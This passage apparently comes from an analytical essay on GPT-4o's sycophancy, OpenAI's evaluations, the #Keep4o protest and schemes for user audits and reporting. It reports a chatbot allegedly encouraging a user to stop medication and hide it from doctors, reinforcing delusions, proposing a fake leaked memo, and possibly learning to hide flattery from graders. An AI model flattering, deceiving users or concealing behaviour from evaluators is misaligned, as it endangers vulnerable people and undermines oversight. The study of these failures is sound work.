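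Several of the cases concern events long after OpenAI withdrew the April update. Adams and her son died in early August 2025, more than three months after the rollback. In another case, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) dates his conversations with ChatGPT to between January and April 2026. The family says the conversations began with a sensible question, whether Stoicism was a cult, and became harmful over three months of discussing philosophy. If so, someone reading the first exchanges would have had no cause for alarm.

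The case of Bowen Wan is the most closely connected to the complaints of April 2025. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged their daughter, who had epilepsy, to stop taking her prescribed medication and to hide this from her doctors. She died in February 2026. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the company removed GPT-4o from the app the day after her death. The article adds that the allegations are unproven and that OpenAI had yet to answer them in court.

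Some of the other plaintiffs may have used the withdrawn version during the few days it was available. But OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly, so several months of chats could include several versions, and the April version could account for only a small part of them.

### A warning about one update

The April complaints did contain a warning about these harms. From GPT-4o's replies about medication and prophets, users could reasonably infer that it might encourage people who were really ill. The Wan family alleges a similar failure in a later version of the same model.

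The problem extended further than most people thought. Posts about therapy and attachment had been increasing since around May 2024, and the donated logs include harmful conversations with GPT-5. Most people blamed only the latest update, or at most the last two, so a rollback seemed enough, but it could not remove risks that the March version shared.

The examples also gave a poor idea of what a harmful conversation looks like. Most were single replies to short prompts, and several of the users were joking or pretending. In the donated logs, people formed beliefs and attachments over hundreds or thousands of messages. Many of those messages would look merely affectionate or enthusiastic on their own, so screenshots of them would not stand out.

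The complaints also didn't show the scale of the problem. If the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania was the same in April as OpenAI estimated in October, about 350,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have shown such signs in the week of the update.

Once the older version was back, most people who had found the flattery annoying had no reason to keep posting about it. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o attracted much less attention until some of them campaigned to get it back in August 2025.

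## Did later models flatter less, and did users want that?

Measurements since the rollback suggest that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, flattered people less than GPT-4o did. But thousands of users protested when it replaced GPT-4o, and OpenAI brought the older model back for paying subscribers. This was the second time in under four months that the company had reversed a decision after complaints on the same websites.

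### What OpenAI promised

In its long explanation of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to change how it released models. It would treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to stop a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only contrary evidence was a rough measurement or a tester's impression. It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process. It planned to let volunteers try some new models in an "alpha" phase and comment before launch. It would also announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.

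OpenAI's promise about evaluations is the easiest to check, and the company kept it for its next major model. The *GPT-5 System Card*, which describes the company's tests of the model, lists lower sycophancy among GPT-5's main advances and gives scores for it. In October 2025, OpenAI also created a test set for emotional reliance, which its release process in April had not covered.

Outsiders can hardly check OpenAI's promise to stop launches. If the company had held back an update in June 2025 because its testers disliked the tone, nobody else would have known unless it said so. A published sycophancy score shows that OpenAI measured the behavior, but not that a bad score would have stopped the release.

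The evidence on alpha testing is weak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real uses of the model before its release. But OpenAI designed GPT-5.5 for work such as coding, research and spreadsheets, so these partners may have had little reason to ask it about a quarrel or a poem. The alpha testing OpenAI described in May 2025 was closer to an open invitation to interested users.

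OpenAI's record on communication is mixed. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the 15 August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with the version that replaced it on 3 October. The addendum gave users far more information than they got about the April update, but OpenAI published it only after the new version was in use. Users also complained that OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August without warning. When the company retired the model in 2026, it gave 15 days' notice.

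### What the company measured

OpenAI measured GPT-5's sycophancy in two ways before the launch. Its offline evaluation used realistic messages that could draw a bad reply. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, where lower is better. A version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers did better than both. The system card's wording, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, is easy to misread because it names the new model first but gives the old model's score first.

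The online measurement used real conversations from early A/B tests. Compared with GPT-4o, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI called these results preliminary.

The offline score fell by 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052, which is fairly close to the reductions measured online. Neither measurement shows how often ChatGPT flattered people in ordinary use. The offline test used messages that could elicit a bad reply, so 0.145 probably overstates the rate in everyday conversations. The online figures are only relative. A 75% reduction would leave 2% of replies sycophantic if GPT-4o's rate had been 8%, but 10% if it had been 40%.

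Both measurements also depend on what OpenAI counts as sycophancy, and outsiders can't repeat the online one because the conversations are private. *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that subtler sycophancy is a large improvement over the obnoxious kind, but warns that training against one visible behavior may teach a model to hide it from users. Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, had raised a similar worry about the system prompt in April. A low score doesn't rule this out, because a grader might miss the same subtle flattery that users miss.

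### What an outside audit found

Kirgis and colleagues ran their simulated conversations with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, so the two models can also be compared. They held 14 conversations with each model in the ChatGPT interface, where research assistants copied every message across by hand, and 14 with each through the API.

Of the eight behaviors they graded, four were undesirable (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four desirable, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. The graders gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3 and could record several in one reply. The main measure is

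mean intensity = total strength of all instances / number of replies.

In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed the undesirable behaviors about three times as intensely as GPT-5 did. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo, then praised the result for reading like a real leak and suggested adding a fake official denial. GPT-5 improved much less on the desirable behaviors and was still more likely to flatter the user than to push back.

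The paper describes GPT-5 as averaging nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn, but the measure also includes strength, so an intensity of 0.9 could mean nine mild compliments in ten replies or three extravagant ones. Readers may find the mild compliments only irritating but the extravagant ones alarming.

The audit was also small. Across 14 conversations, GPT-5's intensity for escalation, or raising the emotional or narrative stakes, averaged 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.5. The standard deviation is larger than the average because a few conversations went much worse than the rest. The researchers used temporary chats, without stored memories, and their 20-turn conversations were far shorter than many in the donated logs.

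Even desirable behavior can look odd in context. GPT-5 repeatedly advised one simulated user to seek help until the user claimed to be calling a crisis line. The user kept sending messages, claiming to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital, and GPT-5 went along with it.

An audit through the API alone would have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. GPT-4o's undesirable behaviors were nearly twice as intense through the API as in the ChatGPT interface, while GPT-5's were less intense. The gap between the models would therefore have been roughly sixfold or more instead of threefold. GPT-4o also suggested outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT interface as through the API.

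The results also depended on when the models were tested. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with mid-August results from SpiralBench, an existing test whose prompts they had borrowed. GPT-4o had hardly changed. GPT-5 showed about ten times as much undesirable behavior as desirable behavior in August, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed, even though the model had the same name.

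OpenAI's update of 3 October may explain the reversal. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and said the update reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%. Kirgis and colleagues don't give the exact days of their tests, so this explanation is uncertain, but some of the improvement they found may have come after GPT-5's launch.

None of these tests included the version that OpenAI withdrew in April, so they can't show how much the rollback achieved. They do suggest that GPT-4o still readily encouraged delusions months after the rollback. *DelusionEval* showed that the problem persisted in later models too.

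### Why the scores don't fit on one scale

| Measurement | Conversations | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, offline | Fixed messages that could draw a bad reply | Sycophancy score | 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5 |
| OpenAI, online | Real ones from early A/B tests | Prevalence of sycophancy | GPT-5 lower by 69% (free users) and 75% (paying users) |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 14 simulated ones per model in the ChatGPT interface | Strength of four undesirable behaviors per reply | GPT-4o about three times as high as GPT-5 |
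| OpenAI, October update | Sensitive ones | Replies short of the company's standards | New version of GPT-5 lower by 65 to 80% |

These results measure different things in different conversations, and the last row compares two versions of GPT-5. They therefore don't show that sycophancy fell by two-thirds and then by two-thirds again.

Two reasonable measures of sycophancy can rank the same models differently. Suppose one chatbot adds a mild compliment to each of 20 replies but always gives sound advice. Another gives 19 plain replies and one that lavishly praises a user for giving up medication. On Kirgis and colleagues' scale, the first has a sycophancy intensity of 20/20, or 1, and the second has at most 3/20, or 0.15, if the grader records that reply as a single strong instance. If a grader counts only replies that put the user's interests at risk, the first chatbot scores 0% and the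 second 5%.

Still, the comparisons consistently suggest that GPT-5 was probably less sycophantic than GPT-4o, at least in conversations like these. The size of the difference depends on the version, the interface and what counts as sycophancy.

### The protest over GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." Within days, Altman acknowledged the complaints and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying subscribers.

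r/ChatGPT received 4,898 posts in the launch week, or about 700 a day, compared with a three-year average of 125 a day. Dai and colleagues found that 1,332 of the launch-week posts (27.2%) contained at least one of three main complaints: anger at a version of the product, dissatisfaction with the removal of GPT-4o and the loss of control, or missing conversations. At least 406 of those 1,332 posts (30.5%) also involved emotional engagement, such as companionship or grief.

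Most of the complaints therefore showed no clear sign of attachment to the chatbot. Some of these users may have been attached without mentioning it, but others had lost conversations or disliked the new model's answers. The 406 also include posts that criticize emotional limits placed on the models, and the people who wrote them may not have been attached to GPT-4o.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that GPT-5 had the worst reception of any OpenAI release they studied. The share of negative Reddit posts rose by 10.3 percentage points after the launch, and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5. People complained that OpenAI had forced the change on them and removed something they valued. They also complained that GPT-5 performed worse and disrupted their writing and coding. These complaints declined after GPT-5.1 came out, although users showed little new enthusiasm. The launch changed the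 model, its manner and people's freedom to choose all at once, so we can't tell from the fall in sentiment how much each change mattered.

OpenAI eventually removed GPT-4o again. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was retiring the model because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

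That figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted the model, because free users couldn't choose it and people tend to keep an app's default. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. But the figure makes it hard to argue that most subscribers found GPT-5 too cold to use.

### What the protesters said

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is the most detailed study of the protest. It covers the English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Removing duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read all the posts, developed ten categories from them, and agreed closely when applying the categories to each post.

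About 13% of the posts (192) described GPT-4o as something the writer depended on for work, and about 27% (402) expressed attachment to it as a companion. About a third (501) did at least one of these, including 93 that did both. Many of the others may have been slogans or short appeals, which can support a campaign without giving the writer's reasons for joining it.

People who depended on GPT-4o for work had learned its habits and built routines around them. One user called it a partner in a creative business and its removal without notice a huge blow. Others objected to GPT-5's manner, and one didn't care if the new model was smarter because "a lot of smart people are assholes." Users attached to GPT-4o often gave it a name and saw the underlying model as part of its identity. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Some said it had helped them through anxiety or depression, and some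 wrote farewells.

Lai also investigated why these private losses became a public dispute about rights, using a program to search each post for phrases about losing a choice and for phrases about rights, consent or having a say. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6%. Language about friendship and grief showed no such pattern.

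This suggests that people who complained about losing a choice tended to describe it as a violation of their rights. The abstract goes further and calls the removal of choice "a key catalyst" of the protest, although the paper elsewhere describes the results as associations. The study contains only posts by people who were already using the hashtag, so it can't show why they joined when others didn't. Someone who says a company "forced" a change on them is also likely to mention consent in the same post, whatever first upset them. The 51.6% figure comes from just 16 posts, and a few prolific accounts could have written many of them.

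### Did users change their minds about flattery?

In both April and August, users campaigned on X and Reddit, appealed to Altman and got a response within days. Nobody has shown that the same people took part in both, so the campaigns don't prove that users demanded less flattery, got it, and then demanded the flattery back. With hundreds of millions of users, ChatGPT could easily have one large group that hated the flattery and another that liked GPT-4o.

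Even a person who joined both campaigns could have been consistent, because someone can enjoy a warm, playful chatbot without wanting it to congratulate people who stop taking their medication. The April complaints were mainly about a version that praised absurd and dangerous plans. By August, OpenAI had withdrawn that version, and the protesters wanted the GPT-4o they had been using since.

The protest is therefore weak evidence that people want sycophancy. Even in controlled experiments, it was hard to tell how much sycophancy people like. A fairer test would give people two versions of the same model with equal abilities and warmth, one of which agreed with their mistakes more often. The experiments on students learning to program suggest that many wouldn't notice the difference.

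The campaigns also produced different evidence. In April, users posted prompts and replies that others could try to reproduce. In August, many described what losing GPT-4o meant to them, which nobody else could test. These posts were good evidence of what their writers wanted, but much poorer evidence of whether GPT-4o was good for them. Only some of the August complaints could be audited, such as the claim that GPT-5 wrote less creatively.

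The April rollback applied to everyone, including people who had liked the withdrawn version. In August, OpenAI offered a choice, but only to paying users. Offering a choice suits a difference in taste, but it works less well if the model some people prefer is also more likely to reinforce a delusion.

### Should OpenAI have listened to the protesters?

People had built work around GPT-4o and lost access to it overnight. That is one reason to listen to them, whatever kind of bond a person can have with a chatbot. A company that removes a tool without notice forces its customers to adapt when they are least prepared. Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend keeping established models available during such transitions where possible.

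The emotional loss also deserves some weight, even for someone who thinks the attachment was a mistake. Lai cites earlier research on users of Soulmate, a companion app, who spoke of its closure as deletion, departure or death. Some tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. Few #Keep4o posts describe such attempts, and Lai suggests that people who saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o couldn't move it elsewhere, which left protest as their only option. Lai proposes that companies plan for retiring such models by offering archives, optional access to old versions, or ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new model.

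Another argument rests on autonomy. Adults may choose books, friends and hobbies that other people consider bad for them, and a company needs a good reason to override such a choice. When users asked for less flattery in April, OpenAI took their accounts of their own experience seriously. Dismissing such accounts in August only because the request was less comfortable would have been inconsistent.

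The main argument against the protesters is that GPT-4o's own behavior may have produced part of their attachment to it. If a chatbot validates people, tells them they are special and keeps responding for as long as they like, some will badly want to keep it, whether or not it does them good. Some people in the donated logs of delusional conversations were deeply attached to the chatbot that reinforced their beliefs.

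This argument needs separate evidence that the model harms people, because good friends and good therapists also cause attachment by being kind and attentive, and nobody takes that as a reason to remove them. The audit by Kirgis and colleagues provides some evidence, since it found that GPT-4o reinforced delusions more than GPT-5 did. But they tested the models with simulated users on subjects chosen to provoke trouble, while many of the protesters wanted help with fiction or someone to joke with. The protesters' posts don't show that GPT-4o had harmed them, and the claim that it had helped some of them may be true.

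The two sides disagree more about whether to keep a model than about how to remove it. If people depend on GPT-4o unhealthily, taking it away overnight could hurt them more than a gradual change, so notice and a transition period make sense on either view. By that standard, OpenAI handled the 2026 retirement better than the 2025 launch, although two weeks is still short notice for the end of what some people considered a friendship. Permanent access is harder to justify if a safer model can do most of the same things, especially for users in crisis.

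OpenAI may have data that would help settle the question. In August 2025, free users lost GPT-4o permanently, while subscribers soon got it back. The company could compare how heavy users in each group fared over the following months, for example by measuring how often their conversations showed signs of distress. Because subscribers and free users differ in other ways, it would have to compare people whose earlier use was similar. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the conversations.

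### What power did users have?

Shen and colleagues connect user audits with two older ideas about people who lack formal power. One is everyday resistance, which they take from Michel de Certeau and James Scott. It means working against a system in small, often unnoticed ways rather than through organized revolt. People did something like this when they told ChatGPT that a stranger had written their essay, to get an honest opinion. This helped them but didn't change the chatbot for anyone else.

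The other idea is Nancy Fraser's notion of a counterpublic, a place where members of disadvantaged groups can discuss their situation apart from the dominant public debate and form their own view of it. #Keep4o partly fits this description, because people who might have been ridiculed elsewhere could use the hashtag to describe their grief and defend it as reasonable. The April complaints fit less well, because journalists, technology executives and a former interim head of OpenAI quickly supported them. It is also debatable whether ChatGPT subscribers are a disadvantaged group in Fraser's sense, though they had little power over OpenAI.

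*Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) offers a more detailed scheme. It collects 96 cases in which people without control over an algorithm responded to harm from it, and sorts 169 responses into nine types. These types serve three broad strategies: people protect themselves or others within the system, put pressure on whoever runs it, or strengthen their own position by gathering information and allies. One response can serve more than one strategy.

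ChatGPT's users tried all three. To protect themselves, some wrote custom instructions against flattery, and some were building their own versions of GPT-4o before its retirement, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI kept the model available through the API, which gave programmers a way to keep using it that most users lacked. Users put pressure on the company through public complaints and lawsuits, and they strengthened their own position by testing each other's prompts and gathering under a hashtag.

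Users' efforts to protect themselves have limits because they usually work within the system's own rules. DeVrio and colleagues point out that Booking.com's guests could not get around its minimum score by changing their ratings. Custom instructions do not retrain ChatGPT, and a homemade copy of GPT-4o still depends on OpenAI as long as it uses the company's API.

Collective pressure has achieved more in other cases. After students and teachers protested against exam grades calculated by an algorithm, the authorities replaced them with teachers' grades. Uber and Lyft drivers raised their fares by switching off their apps at the same time, which made the companies' software register a shortage of drivers. This worked because the drivers could jointly withhold something the companies needed immediately. ChatGPT's users could cancel subscriptions or stop rating replies, but one person's cancellation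 means little to a company of that size, and few #Keep4o posts describe people leaving. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that revenue gave their complaints extra weight.

DeVrio and colleagues did not try to measure which responses work, and they drew their cases from documented events, so attempts that failed unnoticed are probably missing. Their scheme is therefore better for describing what users attempted than for explaining why OpenAI gave in. They do identify obstacles that applied here: faults in an opaque system are hard to trace, and some people trust a machine so much that they blame themselves for its mistakes, as some of the programming students did.

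They also describe an "algorithmic contract", in which people in theory agree to hand over information about themselves in return for a useful service, but many can't realistically refuse, and companies set the terms. This fits ChatGPT only partly, because nobody had to use it for companionship and competing chatbots were easy to find. But a person with two years of conversations and a routine built around one model could not move that model to another service, and had no say in how long OpenAI would keep it available.

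Users had influence in 2025. In April and again in August, they embarrassed OpenAI into reversing a decision within days. But the company chose the remedy each time. In April it judged the March version of GPT-4o a good enough replacement, and in August it gave the model back only to subscribers. In February 2026 a smaller group of users fought to keep GPT-4o, and OpenAI retired it anyway, citing a usage figure that only it could calculate. It did not have to show how many of the remaining users depended on the model or what happened to them afterward.

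## Can user reports be gathered and tested more reliably?

The posts that led OpenAI to act in 2025 were mostly screenshots and personal accounts spread across several websites, and only the company could check them against its own records. To get better evidence from users, researchers have proposed tools that help people test a suspicion properly and schemes for collecting many reports and looking for patterns. Most of these are still prototypes, and researchers have tried many of them only on systems other than chatbots.

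### Helping users run better tests

Auditing a whole system can mean judging thousands of its outputs, which few volunteers will do. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a tool that reduces this work for auditing software that rates how toxic online comments are. A user rates a small number of comments, and IndieLabel uses these, along with ratings by the people who labeled the software's training data, to predict how the user would rate all the others. The user can then examine where these predictions differ from the software's ratings, pick out likely errors and write a report.

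Seventeen people without technical training tried IndieLabel and found problems that formal audits had already identified, as well as others that had received less attention. For example, the software they audited missed veiled hate but flagged slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed.

The method works because the user and the software rate the same comments, so their ratings are easy to compare. It would help less with flattery, because if a user likes one flattering reply, the tool will predict that they would like the others too, and it will find nothing to report.

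*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned the whole process into a series of steps on one website, with the aim of producing reports that companies could use. In earlier interviews with Deng, Shen and colleagues, practitioners said they often hired people through crowdsourcing platforms to audit their products, but struggled to learn anything useful from the results.

WeAudit lets users test programs that make pictures from written prompts. A user starts by exploring prompts, with 50 examples from expert audits for inspiration. They then inspect the pictures, often comparing the results of two prompts side by side, and reflect on whom the pictures might harm. To report a problem, they answer set questions about what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and how the pictures would look without the problem. Other users can discuss the report in a forum, and a separate group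 verifies it.

In the main study, 45 students spent 40 minutes auditing the image generator Stable Diffusion and wrote 164 reports. About three-quarters of the reports compared two prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until seeing that the pictures of "Indian people" were much better quality.

Students who looked at more of the examples also reported more problems per prompt, although keen students may have done more of both. But some reports were only slight variations on the examples, and race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups. WeAudit showed students which topics others had neglected, and some responded, but most still chose popular topics.

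To verify the reports, 84 crowdworkers judged whether each was clear and whether they understood why its writer found the pictures harmful. On average, about 80% understood, and when they didn't, the usual reason was unclear writing. In a few cases, everyone on the research team understood the harm but most crowdworkers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that the writers of these reports belonged to minorities that were rare among the crowdworkers. A majority vote could therefore discard the reports that experts are least able to replace.

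The crowdworkers checked whether a report made sense but not how common the fault was, because they did not rerun the prompts. For a chatbot, the fault's frequency matters more, since even a clear report may describe a reply that the chatbot gives once in a thousand attempts.

Ten practitioners who evaluate AI products then reviewed WeAudit and its reports. They particularly valued explanations of why something was harmful and to whom. One also liked a checkbox for marking that a problem concerned the writer's own identity, because it gave a report more weight without requiring detailed personal data. Some wanted users to rate each problem's severity, and they expected to need software to summarize large numbers of reports. The practitioners only gave opinions about what they could act on, and nobody tracked whether the reports led a company to fix anything. The study also had no group that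 audited without WeAudit, so it can't show how much the tool improved the students' audits.

### How much of the work can AI do?

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (September 2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues did include such a comparison. They gave AI helpers part of the work of auditing a shopping chatbot. One helper suggested test messages, but the person chose what to send and read the replies. Another flagged possible failures for the person to confirm, and a third drafted the report. A fourth sorted the finished reports for the company's practitioners, who decided what mattered.

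Each of 71 students spent 12 minutes auditing with this help and 12 minutes without it. With the help, the average share of test messages that produced a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and students tried a wider range of approaches. The messages they wrote themselves also produced failures more often when the help was available (12.9%, against 4.4% without it), perhaps because the students had learned from the suggestions.

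Some of the improvement may reflect more lenient judgments rather than better tests. The students decided for themselves whether a test had succeeded, and when they had help, they had usually just read an AI's assessment. The helper flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted tests, and the students recorded the same type of failure in 264 of those. Only 51 of the 310 ultimately counted as successes, so students may have simply left many of the matching labels in place. They also submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. Park and colleagues acknowledge that independent experts would have to judge the conversations to separate the two effects.

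Besides a list of failures, the four practitioners interviewed wanted to know what the students had tested, including the tests that found nothing. They also wanted to replay a test that had exposed a failure, to see if it still did so after a fix. They asked whether the AI helpers were up to date and varied enough. This concern is reasonable because the helpers and the shopping chatbot all ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and could easily share blind spots.

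People and AI should probably divide the work differently in an audit of flattery. AI could take a prompt that worries a user, send it 50 times, and then send it another 50 times with one detail changed. This is tedious for a person and requires little judgment. People could then read the replies before seeing any AI's verdict, because a user contributes little if an AI both decides what counts as flattery and writes the report.

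### Adding reports together

Even a careful report describes only one person's experience. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes continuously collecting such reports about a particular system, combining them to see how the system behaves, and acting when they show a problem.

A reporting scheme's powers depend on who runs it. The developer knows when it changed the model and can fix a fault, but it can also ignore or conceal the findings. An outside organization can go to the press or to court but knows little beyond what the reports contain. An organization that uses the product, such as a hospital, can't repair it but can warn its staff and press the supplier to fix it. Hospital clinicians, for example, have reported mistakes by an AI tool that writes notes of medical appointments.

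Dai and colleagues sketch a reporting scheme for ChatGPT in which users would send OpenAI a transcript with their comments. If the reports showed a pattern of dangerous flattery, that would lead to a rollback and an investigation of OpenAI's tests. They know of no scheme for AI in mainstream use that fully meets their definition of such a system.

Dai and colleagues suggest that X accidentally helped gather user reports in April 2025. Likes and reposts brought similar complaints together, so OpenAI could see that many people agreed. Around the same time, Reddit threads described partners and relatives with spiritual delusions that ChatGPT seemed to encourage, but these drew a less decisive response. The researchers think one reason may be that Reddit presents such cases as individual stories.

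The difference between the websites probably explains only a small part of this. Complaints about flattery were also among the top posts on Reddit that weekend, and OpenAI could deal with them by restoring an older model. Delusions that develop over weeks of conversation can't be fixed so easily. OpenAI eventually published estimates and changes concerning psychosis and mania in October 2025.

### When some people report more readily than others

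A collection of reports can also show whether a system harms one group more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, by Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), starts by comparing a group's share of reports with its share of users. If teenagers are 20% of a chatbot's users but send 35% of the reports, they are overrepresented by a factor of 0.35/0.20, or 1.75.

This could mean that the chatbot harms teenagers more often or that teenagers complain more readily. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues use the number of reports per case of harm:

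relative risk = (group's share of reports / group's share of users) ÷ (group's reports per harm / everyone's reports per harm)

Relative risk is how often the group suffers the harm compared with the average user. Most harm goes unreported, so nobody knows the number of reports per harm, and the analyst has to assume a limit. If teenagers send at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average user, their relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4. The table shows how much the result depends on this assumption, using invented numbers for a group that makes up 20% of users.

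| Group's share of reports | Its reports per harm, compared with average | Its relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 | 1.75 |
| 35% | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 35% | 1.75 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 2 |

In the third row, the chatbot treats teenagers no worse than anyone else, but they complain more. In the last row, it harms them twice as often as the average user, but they report so rarely that their share of the reports looks normal. The method can only detect groups that are overrepresented among the reports, so it would miss this harm. Flattery could easily produce this kind of error, because the people it misleads most may be the least likely to complain.

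The analyst can test many groups at once with anytime-valid tests, which limit the risk of wrongly deciding that a group is overrepresented. These tests can't check the assumption about who reports. The analyst must also know each group's share of all users, and only OpenAI could estimate those shares well for ChatGPT.

Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US government database. The researchers compared 29 groups by age and sex, looking for any that accounted for more than twice its expected share of reports. One of their tests would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Later studies confirmed that young men were the most affected group. But they already knew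 to look at myocarditis, whereas in 2021 doctors first had to notice unusual cases.

A second, harder trial used records of US mortgage applications from 2019, in which lenders refused financially healthy applicants from some groups unusually often. Nobody had sent reports, so Dai and colleagues simulated them. In the least helpful simulation, applicants with poor finances were the most likely to complain about a refusal. The same kind of test still picked out groups with an average relative risk of about 1.7. At one setting, a faster but less rigorous test picked groups with an average of only 1.05, meaning they were hardly worse off than anyone else.

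Caution also slowed detection. In the simulation where applicants with healthy finances complained most, the more reliable test needed about 640 reports to detect a group overrepresented by a factor of 1.2, and more than 16,000 when the researchers raised the factor to 1.8. When two groups are harmed equally, the method tends to find the larger one first, so harm to a small group may go undetected for a long time.

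### Where can a user send a report?

Existing channels differ in who may file a report and whether anyone must respond.

| Channel | Who files | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Outsiders submit incidents, typically news events | The database publishes them |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Nobody, since software collects news headlines | The monitor lists them |
| US consumer finance complaints | Any member of the public | The financial company must respond |
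| VAERS | Patients may; vaccine makers and health professionals must | Government agencies look for unusual patterns |

The two AI databases are useful records of events that have already become public. A typical entry describes New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. The databases are less suited to reports from users whose chatbot praised a bad decision, because they cover all AI systems and mostly record how people used them, not how a particular model tends to reply.

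Companies also have their own reporting channels. Dai and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Longpre and colleagues for disclosing flaws in AI systems, which includes a standard report form and a sample procedure for handling reports. This would help someone who finds a flaw get it to the right person. But disclosure schemes such as bug bounties usually deal with one report at a time. If 300 people each report that a chatbot was a little too encouraging, a company could close every report as minor and miss the pattern.

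The consumer finance database has the same weakness. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency, passes each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond. Researchers have found troubling trends by analyzing the complaints together, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted. Requiring companies to reply helps the people who complain, but someone also has to review the complaints together.

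Governments have endorsed reports from the public without settling how they should work. Articles 85 and 87 of the EU's 2024 AI Act cover reports by individuals, and the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI encourages feedback from users. Dai and colleagues consider such texts too general to serve as a design for a reporting system. A 2023 US executive order required the health department to set up a central record of harmful AI incidents, but the order was revoked in January 2025.

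### Donating conversations

A form where users describe what happened can't recover messages they have forgotten or left out. Researchers who want the full record can ask people to donate it. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, did this for YouTube in 2020 and 2021 with a browser extension called RegretsReporter. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching, and that speakers of languages other than English had the worst experience. A similar project, FairFare, collected ride-hailing drivers' pay records, which helped drivers organize and influenced legislation.

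Moore and colleagues also obtained their logs of delusional conversations from donors, but a chat log reveals far more than a list of videos does. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may describe their own illness, their partner's drinking and a friend's affair. They can agree to share their own information, but the partner and friend haven't agreed to share theirs. Removing names may not be enough, since a few details about a job and a family can identify a person. Removing those details as well protects people better, but may leave readers unable to tell whether the chatbot's advice was sensible.

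Researchers could reduce this problem by asking users for less data. Someone studying flattery might need only the conversations in which a user asked for advice. Software on the user's computer could count certain behaviors in them and send back only the totals. Outsiders would then have to trust that the software had counted correctly, and nobody could check the text to investigate an unexpected result.

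A company doesn't need users to donate conversations because it already has them. Anthropic's Clio, for instance, sorts batches of Claude chats by what people use them for. This method covers people who would never file a report, but it doesn't show which replies they found harmful, and the company decides what to publish.

### Unpaid work, false reports and shifted duties

All these schemes ask users for effort, and companies benefit from it. Testing can also be unpleasant, because auditors may have to read harmful replies or invent dangerous situations. Deng and colleagues chose students for their first study of WeAudit partly to avoid burdening marginalized communities, even though such audits most need those communities' knowledge.

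Paying users would be fairer, but it changes what they report. If a company pays only for confirmed faults, users will look for faults that are easy to prove. One practitioner suggested bonuses for neglected topics, which seems better because it rewards people for looking where others haven't. Customers who complain about something that bothered them need an easy form and an answer, but a company that spends less on testers because it expects such complaints is using unpaid labor.

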